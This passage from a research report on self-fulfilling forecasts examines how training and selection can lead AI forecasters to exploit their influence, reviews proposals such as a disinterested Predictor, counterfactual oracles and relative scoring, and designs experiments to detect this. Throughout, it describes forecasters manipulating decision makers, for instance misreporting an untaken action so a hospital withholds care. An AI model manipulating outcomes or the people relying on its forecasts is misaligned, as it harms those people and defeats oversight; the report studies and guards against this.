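Treutlein and Hudson give the obvious objection to the fourth step. A model can't affect historical data, so pursuing influence brings no advantage in training on them, and the model may never learn to do it. But such training also doesn't penalize a model that would pursue its influence if it had any.

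Training on old records penalizes mistakes about which events the model can influence. If a model wrongly believed that it could affect an old event that had a 60% chance of happening, and reported 1 instead of 0.6, its expected loss would be 0.40 instead of 0.24. Only a model that can tell fairly accurately where it has influence would keep the disposition to pursue that influence through such training.

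Ordinary training on new outcomes would also work against this disposition, since each update would tend to move a report of 1 back towards 0.6. The disposition is therefore most likely to last if developers train a model on events it can't affect, freeze it, and only then let it make forecasts that can affect events.

Another objection is that a loss function can shape a model without giving it a desire for low loss. This is a good reason to doubt that the model will aim for low loss in particular, but it doesn't rule out some other aim that influence would serve. If we don't know the aim, though, we can't predict which way the model's forecasts will lean, and the argument for a report of 1 no longer works.

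In the discussion of John_Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden took a middle position. He thought that if a model's predictions affected its training data, training would favour a model that finds fixed points, because its predictions would come true. But he agreed that a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. His point about fixed points is about a model representing its influence. A model that knows the influence map can go straight to 0.6, and ordinary training rewards it for doing so, but not for going on to 1.

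Which procedure a model learns from historical data therefore depends on which is easier for training to find. If the model learns only to forecast, ignoring its influence is simpler, since calculating that influence would never change its answers on that data. Ignoring influence may not be simpler for a model that has also learned to plan, for example through reinforcement learning on other tasks, because it could reuse that ability when forecasting. Many current language models have had such training, so an argument about training on historical data alone applies only partly to them.

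### Knowing about influence without using it

A model can represent its influence map without using it to lower its loss. Treutlein and Hudson describe a form of reasoning that works like a stop-gradient inside the model. When the model chooses a report, it treats its current belief about the outcome as fixed, just as ordinary training treats each recorded outcome as fixed.

They represent this as a game between two parts of a system. One part chooses the report, p, to minimize expected loss given the system's belief, q. The other part sets q to match f(p), the probability that would result from publishing p. The game is in equilibrium when neither part could do better by changing its choice alone.

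In equilibrium under a strictly proper loss, the report matches the belief and the belief matches f(p), so every equilibrium is a fixed point, as is every stable prediction. In the main example, the only equilibrium is 0.6. A report of 1 is not an equilibrium because the belief would then be 0.8, and the reporting part could lower its loss by changing the report to 0.8.

The result changes if the reporting part moves first and takes into account how the belief will respond. It then chooses the report with the lowest loss when q = f(p), which is 1. The system has the same information about its influence in both versions, and the only difference is whether it uses that information to choose the report.

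An agent might also reason in the first way because it follows causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes. If such an agent believed that its report was linked to the outcome without causing it, it would take the outcome's probability as given, and Treutlein and Hudson note that it could settle only on a fixed point. This would not protect the bank, because a published forecast does cause depositors to withdraw their money.

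Treutlein and Hudson prefer a system with an internal stop-gradient to one without, because it reports what it believes and doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. They still think the safest systems would predict only events that those systems cannot influence. If there are several fixed points, the one that a stop-gradient system reaches depends on where it starts and how it searches. In the bank run example, an arbitrary first guess could determine whether the system forecasts 10% or 90%, and the bank's survival might depend on that forecast.

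### A predictor designed to have no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives the most detailed recent proposal for a system that represents its influence without pursuing it. The proposed system, called the Predictor, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a broad prior on a fixed body of data.

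The design treats most of the data as records of what people said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data shows only that the website made this claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

The proposal also requires training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that the objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoints may not reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real outcomes and selecting the checkpoint that had the lowest error after release. Developers may still add later outcomes to a new Predictor's training data as ordinary records, so the proposal allows the slower feedback loop of repeated retraining.

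The Predictor can still answer questions about its own influence. In the main example, it would give the event a 60% chance if the system publishes 0.6 and an 80% chance if the system publishes 1. Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that stays accurate after publication, so here it would publish 0.6. If several forecasts qualify, it chooses between them by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. In the bank run example, it could choose 10%. The Predictor meets the first two of the four requirements, and the comparison and the aim are in code that people can read.

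This arrangement is only as good as the criteria in the Scaffold. When no forecast stays accurate after publication, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the one that comes closest. For the hospital that gives extra care only when the predicted risk of death is above 70%, this rule would produce a forecast of exactly 70%, and no one would get the extra care.

A safety check called the Guardrail might not prevent this. It blocks a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with publishing nothing. If the hospital gives no extra care when it has no forecast, 90% of these patients die with or without the forecast, so publishing it adds no harm. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding a forecast is the cautious choice, and that other cases need separate analysis. A Scaffold could also include a criterion that puts the patients'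 survival ahead of a close match.

#### What the invariance rules out

Bengio and colleagues make the idea of having no stake precise using shuffles of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if applying the same shuffle to every question doesn't change its answers. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property.

One of their examples shows why this matters even for accurate forecasts. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance of a rise anywhere from 25% to 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate once published, so a system could steer the number without making a false forecast. To steer it to +5, the system would have to forecast a more than 50% chance of a rise at both +3 and −3. Invariance forbids this, because the forecasts at those two points must differ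 from 50% by equal amounts in opposite directions.

But a system that steered the number towards zero would pass, since it would push the number down at +3 and up at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also say the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in language, but they don't analyse this.

#### The safety theorem

A real Predictor would only approximate the posterior, and it might go wrong in a dangerous way. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit even with the Guardrail in place. Their main theorem states that, at any point in training,

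probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by loss, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions. Its significance depends on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

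Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors would not be independent if the model were a learned optimizer. With a single aim, or a single rule such as "understate the risk to this kind of user", it could make all 10,000 errors together. They reply that such a model is still rare among Predictors with a similar loss, and that no training signal leads towards it. Whether this reply is sufficient depends on C. If training favours compact rules, and some of those rules are dangerous, training could multiply the dangerous rules' share enormously.

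Historical data can't distinguish a model that would pursue its influence from one that wouldn't, so Bengio and colleagues argue that models of the first kind are rare. They say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't need C. If training gets close enough to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the Guardrail, then the trained Predictor is safe too. The result doesn't establish that the posterior is safe, which depends on whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers.

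Neither result covers deliberate misuse, errors due to limited data or computing power, data chosen to steer the Predictor, agents built on top of it, or several Predictors that affect one another. Bengio and colleagues have not yet built or tested the system. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not give a complete method for doing it. They also require the Predictor to be trained from scratch instead of built from an existing language model, so the theorem offers little reassurance about the systems in use today.

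### How the disposition arose and what produces it now

On Hudson's list, population-based training, economic competition and generalization from old data explain how a model came to exploit its influence, while search explains how the finished model chooses its forecasts. The same model can belong in two places on the list, because selection or reward can create a model that reasons about its influence.

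Suppose an outer loop compares forecasters that work in two equally common kinds of town. In one, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and reporting 1 gives the lowest loss. In the other, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and reporting 0 gives the lowest loss.

| Forecaster | Loss in the first kind of town | Loss in the second kind of town | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reports the honest fixed point | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
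| Calculates the report with the lowest loss | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If all the towns were of the first kind, the outer loop would not favor the forecaster that calculates over the one that always reports 1. With both kinds of town, always reporting 1 does worse than honest reporting, and the forecaster that calculates does best. If the outer loop keeps that forecaster, selection explains why the developers have this model, reasoning about influence explains what the model does, and the two explanations are compatible.

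A forecaster that had learned to report 1 in the first kind of town and 0 in the second would do equally well. It would only need to tell the two kinds apart, as the chatbot in the therapy experiment told users apart by their favourite colours. As the settings become more varied, the list of habits gets longer and harder to learn, so selection increasingly favours a model that can calculate. But the outer loop can't select a calculation that the model lacks the capacity to perform. The learner in Krueger and colleagues' first test stored only two numbers, so selection alone explains its behaviour.

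Knowing how such a model arose helps developers avoid producing another. They also need to know how this model chooses its reports if they are to predict what it will do in a new situation.

### Is there a clear line between habit and search?

Demski doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between a system that searches for self-fulfilling predictions and one that merely arrives at them. In the discussion of John_Maxwell's post, he imagines someone who often asks a predictor what they are going to do, and then tends to do it. At first, the predictor forecasts their behaviour as it would anyone's. The forecasts make the person a little more regular, and the predictor learns the new regularities. Eventually the forecasts that work best as suggestions become fixed, so the two arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction although neither was looking for one.

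Demski adds that a predictor might learn to anticipate this process and skip some of the steps, so that more of the search took place inside the predictor and less in the world. In the main example, a forecaster that goes through 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 over several rounds of retraining isn't searching for anything. But a later version that has learned how such sequences tend to continue might go straight from 0.4 to 0.6. It would be hard to say when the search had moved inside the model.

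This is a good reason to treat the first three requirements as matters of degree. A model can have a vague or a precise estimate of its influence, and it can compare two possible reports or thousands. But the difference between 0.6 and 1 is still clear in Demski's example, because both the slow process and the shortcut lead to an accurate forecast. To reach 1, the system has to give up accuracy to affect the outcome, and anticipating its own later forecasts wouldn't lead it to do that.

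In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition doesn't depend on what search looks like inside the system. To apply it to a forecaster, we would change the influence map, make sure the forecaster knows about the change, and see whether its report changes too.

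The next table shows what four forecasters would report under four maps, if each knew the map exactly. The fixed point is 0.4 for the map in the third column and 0.6 for the others.

| Forecaster | 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.48 + 0.2p | 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.9 − 0.5p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of reporting 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the honest fixed point | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Aims for low loss | 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.58 |
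| Aims to make the event happen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adaptation alone doesn't show that a model pursues its influence. The honest forecaster changes its report from 0.6 to 0.4 when the map changes from 0.3 + 0.5p to 0.2 + 0.5p, so it counts as an agent on a simple reading of the definition, although its only aim is a correct forecast. A test that separates adaptation from pursuit has to change the map without moving the fixed point. Between the first two columns, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the fixed point stays at 0.6. The honest forecaster's report doesn't change, while the report of the forecaster that aims for low loss drops from 1 to 0.63.

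A forecaster can also pursue its influence without its reports revealing this under most maps. The forecaster that aims to make the event happen reports 1 under all three upward-sloping maps, as does the one with a habit. Its reports reveal this aim only when a higher forecast makes the event less likely, because it then reports 0.

Whether the forecaster counts as an agent also depends on whether it can learn after the map changes. A frozen forecaster with a habit of reporting 1 doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But if policy gradient training created the habit and developers continue that training under the map 0.2 + 0.5p, the forecaster will eventually learn to report 0, as long as it still sometimes tries other reports. The forecaster and its training process together therefore adapt to the effects of their actions.

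## Experiments that change the training process

To find out why a forecaster reports 1 in the main example, researchers can train the same kind of learner many times, changing one part of the training at a time. They can test the effects of retraining, updates that credit a prediction's effects, and selection among runs this way, because developers control all three. They can't directly switch off a model's own pursuit of influence, but training experiments can show whether the other causes are enough to explain a result.

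### A design with three switches

This report proposes the experiment described here. The experiment's predictions and the calculations on other small examples below are also original to this report. The experiment uses the main example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and a population of simple learners that each store one forecast. Researchers would vary three things independently, giving eight versions of the training.

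One experiment varies whose forecasts affect the events a learner trains on. In half the versions, researchers publish the learner's own forecasts and train it on the events that follow. In the other half, they publish a second learner's forecasts, so the first learner has no influence on the events. The second learner has to stay frozen at a forecast away from 0.6. If it retrained too, it would settle at 0.6, the event would happen 60% of the time, and both halves would end with the same forecast. Publishing a frozen forecast of 0.2 makes the event happen 40% of the time, so any learner trained on those events should forecast 0.4.

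Researchers would also change whether the updates include the influence term. A policy gradient includes it if they publish and score the same sampled report. To leave it out, they can publish one sampled report and score another, as in decoupled approval. Because the rest of the training method stays the same, this comparison is cleaner than one between a policy gradient and ordinary refitting. Leaving the term out should lead to an accurate forecast, for the reasons Treutlein and Hudson give in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

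The last change is to how the outer loop chooses survivors. In some versions it copies the learners with the lowest loss, and in others it copies the same number of learners picked at random. Copying has effects of its own, such as making the learners more alike, and turning the outer loop off would remove those effects along with the selection.

| Outcomes follow the forecasts of | Influence term in updates | Survivors chosen | Predicted report |
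|---|---|---|---|
| The learner itself | No | By lottery | 0.6 |
| The learner itself | Yes | By lottery | Near 1 |
| The learner itself | No | By loss | Above 0.6 |
| The learner itself | Yes | By loss | Near 1 |
| Another learner that reports 0.2 | Either | Either | 0.4 |

The bottom row covers four versions, which should all give the same result because a learner with no influence over the event can't gain by trying to influence it. These versions also test for overconfidence. A learner that exaggerates every forecast would report less than 0.4 for an event that happens 40% of the time, whatever caused the event. If the other learner were frozen at 1 instead, the event would happen 80% of the time and the learner in training should report 0.8, which is accurate even though it is well above 0.6.

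A report near 1 is at the edge of the possible range, where a fault in the code could also push a forecast. Researchers could check for this by repeating the experiment with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The fixed point is still 0.6, but the report with the lowest loss is now 0.8, so training that includes the influence term should converge to that report. They would need more data, because reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected loss by only 0.008.

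None of the three switches would explain reports well above 0.6 from a learner trained on its own outcomes, without the influence term and with survivors chosen by lottery. If the learner stores only one number, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the experiment, but a large language model might be trying to influence the outcomes. Researchers would have to check for this early in training, because ordinary updates would keep pulling the model's reports back towards 0.6.

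A failure to find exploitation is harder to interpret. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to exploit an incentive because it lacks the capacity, has trained too briefly or has been unlucky. They therefore used extremely simple environments, where a learner able to discover the incentive would almost certainly act on it. In their prisoner's dilemma test, they also varied how much immediate reward the learner loses by cooperating. Versions where cooperating leaves immediate reward unchanged, or increases it, show how much cooperation to expect from randomness or poor optimization.

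### Starting points and selection pressure

In the lending example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 are both accurate, and the starting point determines which one ordinary retraining reaches. This dependence on the starting point is useful evidence only alongside the result from the main example. The default rate in the lending example changes only at the 0.5 cutoff, so a policy gradient that tries only reports close to its current one would also end at 0.1 or 0.7. In the main example, retraining goes to 0.6 from any start, while the policy gradient goes to 1. With the steeper map f(p) = 0.15 + 0.75p, the policy gradient's result depends on its starting point, but it ends at 0 or 1, where its forecasts are wrong. Retraining is therefore the likely cause if the outcome depends on the start in the lending example, the final forecasts are accurate, and the same training reaches 0.6 in the main example.

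The lending example can also reveal selection. Suppose half the learners in a population started below 0.5 and settled at 0.1, while the rest settled at 0.7. Their expected losses are 0.09 and 0.21. An outer loop that replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth would raise the share at 0.1 from 50% to 70%, then 90%, then 100%. If the loop chose learners at random instead, a small population would still become uniform eventually, but about half of such populations would end at 0.7. A single population could therefore end at 0.1 by chance, so researchers would need to run many.

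If an outer loop causes exploitation, more frequent selection should increase it. Suppose the reports in a large population have a standard deviation of 0.05, each round of training removes a quarter of the average distance to 0.6, and the outer loop measures losses exactly. The average report just after selection is about 0.63 if the loop replaces the worst fifth every ten rounds, and about 0.71 if it does so every round. Changing how often a lottery takes place should not change the average.

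Population size is a less dependable sign of selection. In the same calculation with selection every round, a population of ten averages 0.70 and a population of a thousand averages 0.71, because the outer loop replaces a fifth of the learners in both. Size matters much more if the outer loop fills every place with copies of the best learner. Ten learners would then average about 0.91, and a hundred would reach 1. Size also matters if exploitation is rare to begin with, which is why Krueger and colleagues expected the effect they found. Outside these two cases, a result that doesn't change with population size is weak evidence against selection.

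### What context swapping can prove

Context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of an environment, greatly reduced exploitation in Krueger and colleagues' two simple tests. It might therefore serve as a test for selection. If exploitation stops when swapping begins, the outer loop may have been the cause.

The Q-learning control shows why this inference fails. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping also stopped the Q-learning system from settling on cooperation, although it had no outer loop.

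Swapping worked in both cases because it broke the link between a learner's move and the conditions it faced next. After a swap, a Q-learner's conditions depend on another learner's last move instead of its own. Defecting then has a loss 0.5 lower than cooperating, whatever the other learner did, and the Q-learner can discover this from its own experience.

If swapping removes exploitation, researchers can conclude that it depended on learners returning to conditions they had changed, but not whether it arose through selection, a Q-learner's averages or some other method. Keeping learners in their own environments and choosing survivors by lottery instead of by loss would help to answer that. If exploitation then disappears, selection by loss was the cause. A Q-learner trained alone would keep cooperating because its training involves no selection.

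If exploitation continues under swapping, the influence may be acting before the learner moves, as it does in the main example. A chatbot can likewise change a user's mind and get a good rating within one conversation. Swapping between events or conversations doesn't affect such a model. The copies of the environment may also have diverged, as Krueger and colleagues suspect happened in their news simulation. Or the model may aim for the change itself, regardless of which learner benefits.

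Krueger and colleagues add that removing an incentive is different from prohibiting a behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change its users' interests may still change them, for example by showing them good arguments. So researchers have to compare how much the recommender influences users with and without swapping.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Researchers can also train a model to make conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome under each action someone might take in response. A hospital could ask for a patient's risk of death with and without extra care. If the forecast affects the patient only through the hospital's decision, it can't change either risk.

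Hudson shows that this creates a new conflict of interest. The hospital can score only the forecast for the action it takes, so a forecaster can lie about the other action undetected. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), one action leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and another does so 25% of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If the forecaster claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56.

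The same thing happens in Hudson's intensive-care example, where patients face a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecaster reports these risks honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. The forecaster gets a lower loss by claiming that care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds it, 90% of the patients die as forecast, and the expected loss is 0.09.

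Othman and Sandholm proved that a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best can't solve this problem with one forecaster and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. A rule could favour survival over death, but the developers would then have to state how much they value every possible outcome.

#### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's loss is its ordinary loss minus the average ordinary loss of the others, so the losses add up to zero. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, every forecaster's ordinary loss falls, but none of them gains from it. The decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it.

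Suppose both forecasters report to the hospital a 95% risk of death with care. The hospital withholds care, and each forecaster has a relative loss of zero. If one switches to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital gives care. The honest forecaster's ordinary loss is then 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72, so the honest forecaster's relative loss is about −0.56. Both reporting 95% is therefore not an equilibrium, because either forecaster could lower its relative loss by changing its forecast alone.

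Hudson proves this in general for forecasters who all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every forecaster is honest about that action. The proof covers two ways a lie could lead to a bad choice. If one forecaster makes a poor action look good enough that the decision maker chooses it, another can tell the truth about that action without changing the choice, and so beat the liar. If all the forecasters make the best action look worse than it is, one of them can tell the truth about it, so that the decision maker chooses it, and beat the rest.

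Forecasters have no reason to lie about actions the decision maker doesn't take, but only a weak reason to be honest, since nobody scores those forecasts. Hudson considers a decision maker who always picks an action on which the forecasters disagree. In theory this makes honest forecasts the best strategy for every action, but in practice a tiny error in any forecast could lead to a terrible choice. A safer method is to choose at random among actions the decision maker would accept anyway, which rewards honesty about all of them.

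Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only relative scoring of this kind can provide the guarantee. Such scoring is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and honest conditional forecasts found without it need another explanation.

The guarantee depends on detailed descriptions of the actions. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecaster could lead them to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Adding detail increases the number of actions, but the decision maker can search them by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other. A thousand actions need only about ten comparisons.

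The assumption that forecasters know the same things is harder to satisfy. Suppose the hospital averages two forecasts, which Hudson's theory also allows, and one forecaster knows the true risks while the other always predicts 50%. If the informed forecaster is honest, the hospital gives care and that forecaster's relative loss is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. If it instead predicts a 95% risk with care, the averages are 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the hospital withholds care and the informed forecaster's relative loss improves to −0.16. Hudson leaves differences in information as an open problem, but suggests that they matter less when both forecasts come from the same model.

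### Training manipulation in, then training it out

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A neural network with random weights set the true probability of each outcome, given the context and the action. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best based on the forecasts, but gave every action some chance.

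The models learned to forecast the outcomes under logarithmic loss. Hudson ran the gradient through the decision maker's choice as well as the forecast, so each update included how changing the forecast would affect which action the decision maker took. The experiment compared this training with two forms of relative scoring. One scored a model against an identical copy of itself, which the update treated as fixed. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model and scored them against each other.

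Models trained without relative scoring became the most accurate on the action the decision maker took. Their average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. With either kind of relative scoring, both measures of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Hudson reports that these differences were statistically significant.

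Once manipulation starts, it reinforces itself. If a forecast for some action is inaccurate, the model can lower its loss by making that action less likely. The decision maker then takes the action less often, so the forecast gets less correction and stays inaccurate. If a better forecast would make the action more attractive, the gradient can even oppose the correction.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker's choice and tried three ways of training them to stop. Two were the forms of relative scoring. The third removed the gradient that ran through the choice, so that updates no longer rewarded manipulation.

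Removing the incentive reduced manipulation slowly and incompletely. Scoring the model against an identical copy had much the same effect. The version with two different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further, and gave the decision maker better results. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the incentive, but not over the identical copy.

When a model competes against an identical copy, its relative loss is zero for every action, so it gains nothing by changing the choice. Only the ordinary gradient for each action's forecast remains, weighted by the chance that the decision maker takes that action, which is why two of the methods were so similar. If manipulation has cut an action's chance to 1%, its forecast gets only 1% of the correction it would get if the decision maker always took it. When the two models' forecasts differ, the model with the more accurate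 one can win by getting the neglected action chosen. Hudson suggests that this is how training starts making progress again.

Hudson repeated the experiments with averaged forecasts, squared error, more than two forecasts, a decision maker who considered only the better half of the actions, and models first trained on historical data. None of these changes made a major difference.

The study shows that models will learn to steer a decision if training directly rewards them for it, and that relative scoring can prevent this in a small environment. The gradient included the effect of manipulation from the start, so the study does not test whether manipulation would arise unprompted. It also provides no evidence about selection among runs or about models that discover their influence for themselves.

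Because of this slow recovery, exploitation that continues after researchers switch off an incentive may be a habit that training has not yet removed. With a single forecast, the habit fades quickly. In the main example, if updates stop including the influence term and each one removes a quarter of the distance to 0.6, a report of 1 falls to about 0.62 after ten rounds. But a false claim about an action that nobody takes could last indefinitely. Researchers who use the three-switch design should therefore train each version from scratch instead of changing a switch partway through a run.

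### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

According to Hudson, the concern that an AI system limited to answering questions might manipulate people through its answers goes back to Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They call such a system an oracle. Their counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to manipulate people by scoring an answer only when nobody reads it.

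After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to hide the answer. If the answer is hidden, the developers wait for the outcome and score the answer against it. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle receives a fixed score whatever happens. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to answer as though nobody will read it.

The influence map in the main example only gives the chance of the event after a published forecast. Suppose the chance is 50% when no one publishes a forecast. A counterfactual oracle should report 0.5, even if its updates include the influence term and an outer loop selects it by its loss on hidden answers. If people then read this forecast, the event happens 55% of the time.

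The method therefore predicts what would happen if no one saw the forecast. For the hospital, this is a 90% risk of death if patients get no extra care by default. Doctors need this figure to decide whether to give extra care, even though it is wrong about what happens once they give it. A 50% forecast of a bank run would be less useful to a depositor who wants to know what will happen now that everyone has read it. The method also needs a lot of data, because developers who hide one answer in twenty need twenty forecasts for every outcome they can score.

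This experiment is a strong test because an oracle that kept reporting 1 for both hidden and published answers would have an expected loss of 0.50 on the scored events, compared with 0.25 for an honest report. Training should soon correct this, so if the oracle still reported 1 after long training, that would suggest that the training is not working or that the developers are still selecting models by their results on published forecasts.

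A model that reports 0.5 when its answer will be hidden and 1 when people will read it must have some way to tell the two cases apart. The scoring then doesn't shape its published answers, so they could reflect an aim, a habit from earlier training or no particular influence. Developers can keep the model from distinguishing the cases by waiting until it has answered before choosing at random whether to hide the answer. If its published answers were still skewed toward making events more predictable, an aim of the model's own would become a more serious possibility.

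### Conditional forecasts as a test

Making a forecast conditional removes its influence on the outcome it predicts, without hiding the forecast. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant if its probability, given the condition, doesn't depend on the forecast. One of their examples is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures for different levels of future air pollution. Its forecasts may change how much countries pollute, but they don't change how warm a given amount of pollution makes the planet.

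They prove that such conditions are necessary as well as sufficient if researchers know only which variables can affect which. A correct conditional forecast is then certain to exist only if the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. A forecast conditional only on the hospital's care doesn't meet this requirement if the patient can read it, lose hope and stop taking medicine.

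Even when a correct forecast exists, ordinary scoring may not reward it. In *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken et al. (2026) give an example in which an event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. If the forecaster reports these rates correctly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 40% for both, the decision maker takes the second action. The forecast is wrong, but its expected squared error is only 0.21. Boeken et al. prove that ordinary scoring fails whenever a wrong forecast of an easy case can have a lower expected loss than a perfect forecast of a hard one, which is possible under all the usual scoring rules.

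One of their two solutions is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This aligns the forecaster's incentives with the decision maker's, but someone has to specify what counts as a good result. Hudson objects that this is often difficult and that the outcome might change what the decision maker values. This reward is also a poor choice for experiments on influence, because it gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome.

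The other solution is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true event rate. Expected squared error has two parts:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part is the gap, which Boeken and colleagues call the divergence. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster. In the main example, a report of 0.6 has a gap of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.24, while a report of 1 has a gap of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.16. The dishonest report of 1 has the lower total only because its uncertainty is lower. If researchers score the gap alone, 0.6 is the best report.

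Researchers can't observe the true event rate, so they estimate it from repeated events. If a forecast of 0.6 precedes ten similar events and seven happen, the squared gap between 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.01. Chance would usually produce some gap even if the forecast were correct, so Boeken's estimate subtracts 0.7 × 0.3 / 9, or about 0.023. The result is slightly negative here, but the estimate is correct on average over many groups of events. The method requires at least two independent outcomes for every condition that occurs, so it doesn't work for one-off events.

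This can also solve the hospital's retraining problem. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the outcome is forecast-invariant and every action keeps some chance of happening, a single refit gives correct forecasts that later refits don't change. To meet the second condition, the hospital would have to give care at random to at least a few patients who wouldn't otherwise get it, and withhold it from a few who would. It would then learn both the 90% and the 20%, and stop switching between them. Without that random variation, this score doesn't penalize a false claim about the untaken action, so the claim might persist even though nothing rewards it.

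| Change to training | What continued exploitation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Score only hidden answers | A leftover habit, selection on published answers, or an aim of the model's own |
| Conditional forecasts with ordinary loss | Little, since the forecaster can still lower its loss by steering the choice of action |
| Conditional forecasts that score only the gap | An effect that the conditions miss, a leftover habit, selection by some other measure, or an aim of the model's own |

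Researchers can fix the action and vary only the forecast to check for an effect that the conditions miss. If patients who all receive extra care die at different rates depending on the forecast they saw, the forecast influences survival through something besides the hospital's decision.

### Selection by the researchers themselves

The way researchers tune training runs is a weakness in all these experiments. They usually try several learning rates, restart runs that go badly and choose when to stop training. If they use the loss on outcomes the learner has influenced to make these choices, they are running an outer loop, and even the version of the experiment that chooses survivors by lottery contains some selection by loss.

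Even a little selection can have a visible effect. If runs in the main example average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a researcher who keeps the best of five will end up with a report of about 0.66 on average. One way to detect this effect is to add more selection on purpose and see how the result changes.

| Runs compared for each one kept | Average report | Average report if every run is already the best of five |
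|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

As the number of runs falls to one, the reports drop back to 0.6 if there is no hidden selection, but stop at 0.66 if there is. The difference is easy to see in the main example because the fixed point is known. In a real system, researchers would have to compare the forecast with the event rate. A published forecast of 0.66 makes the event happen about 63% of the time, and they would need roughly 1,100 outcomes for that gap to be twice its standard error.

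Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the settings, the number of runs and the stopping point in advance, and by reporting every run. If they need to tune something, they can use events that no learner influences, where a low loss comes only from forecasting well or from luck. These rules don't cover choices about the experiment itself. For example, Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning system learned to cooperate only from special starting conditions, so its 10 failures in 30 runs don't estimate how often ordinary Q-learning fails. Journals and readers also select among results, since a striking case of exploitation attracts more attention than a run that settled at 0.6.

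Earlier selection matters only if it rewarded influence. A learning rate that became popular because it worked well on fixed sets of images was not chosen by the kind of comparison that favours a report of 0.7 over 0.6, so a simple learner trained from scratch can come close to having no relevant outer loop. A commercial language model, however, may descend from versions that its developers chose partly by how users behaved, and the records of rejected versions may be incomplete or private. Retraining such a model in eight versions would also cost far more than most researchers can afford, so they can often test only the finished weights of the largest models.

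## Experiments on a finished model

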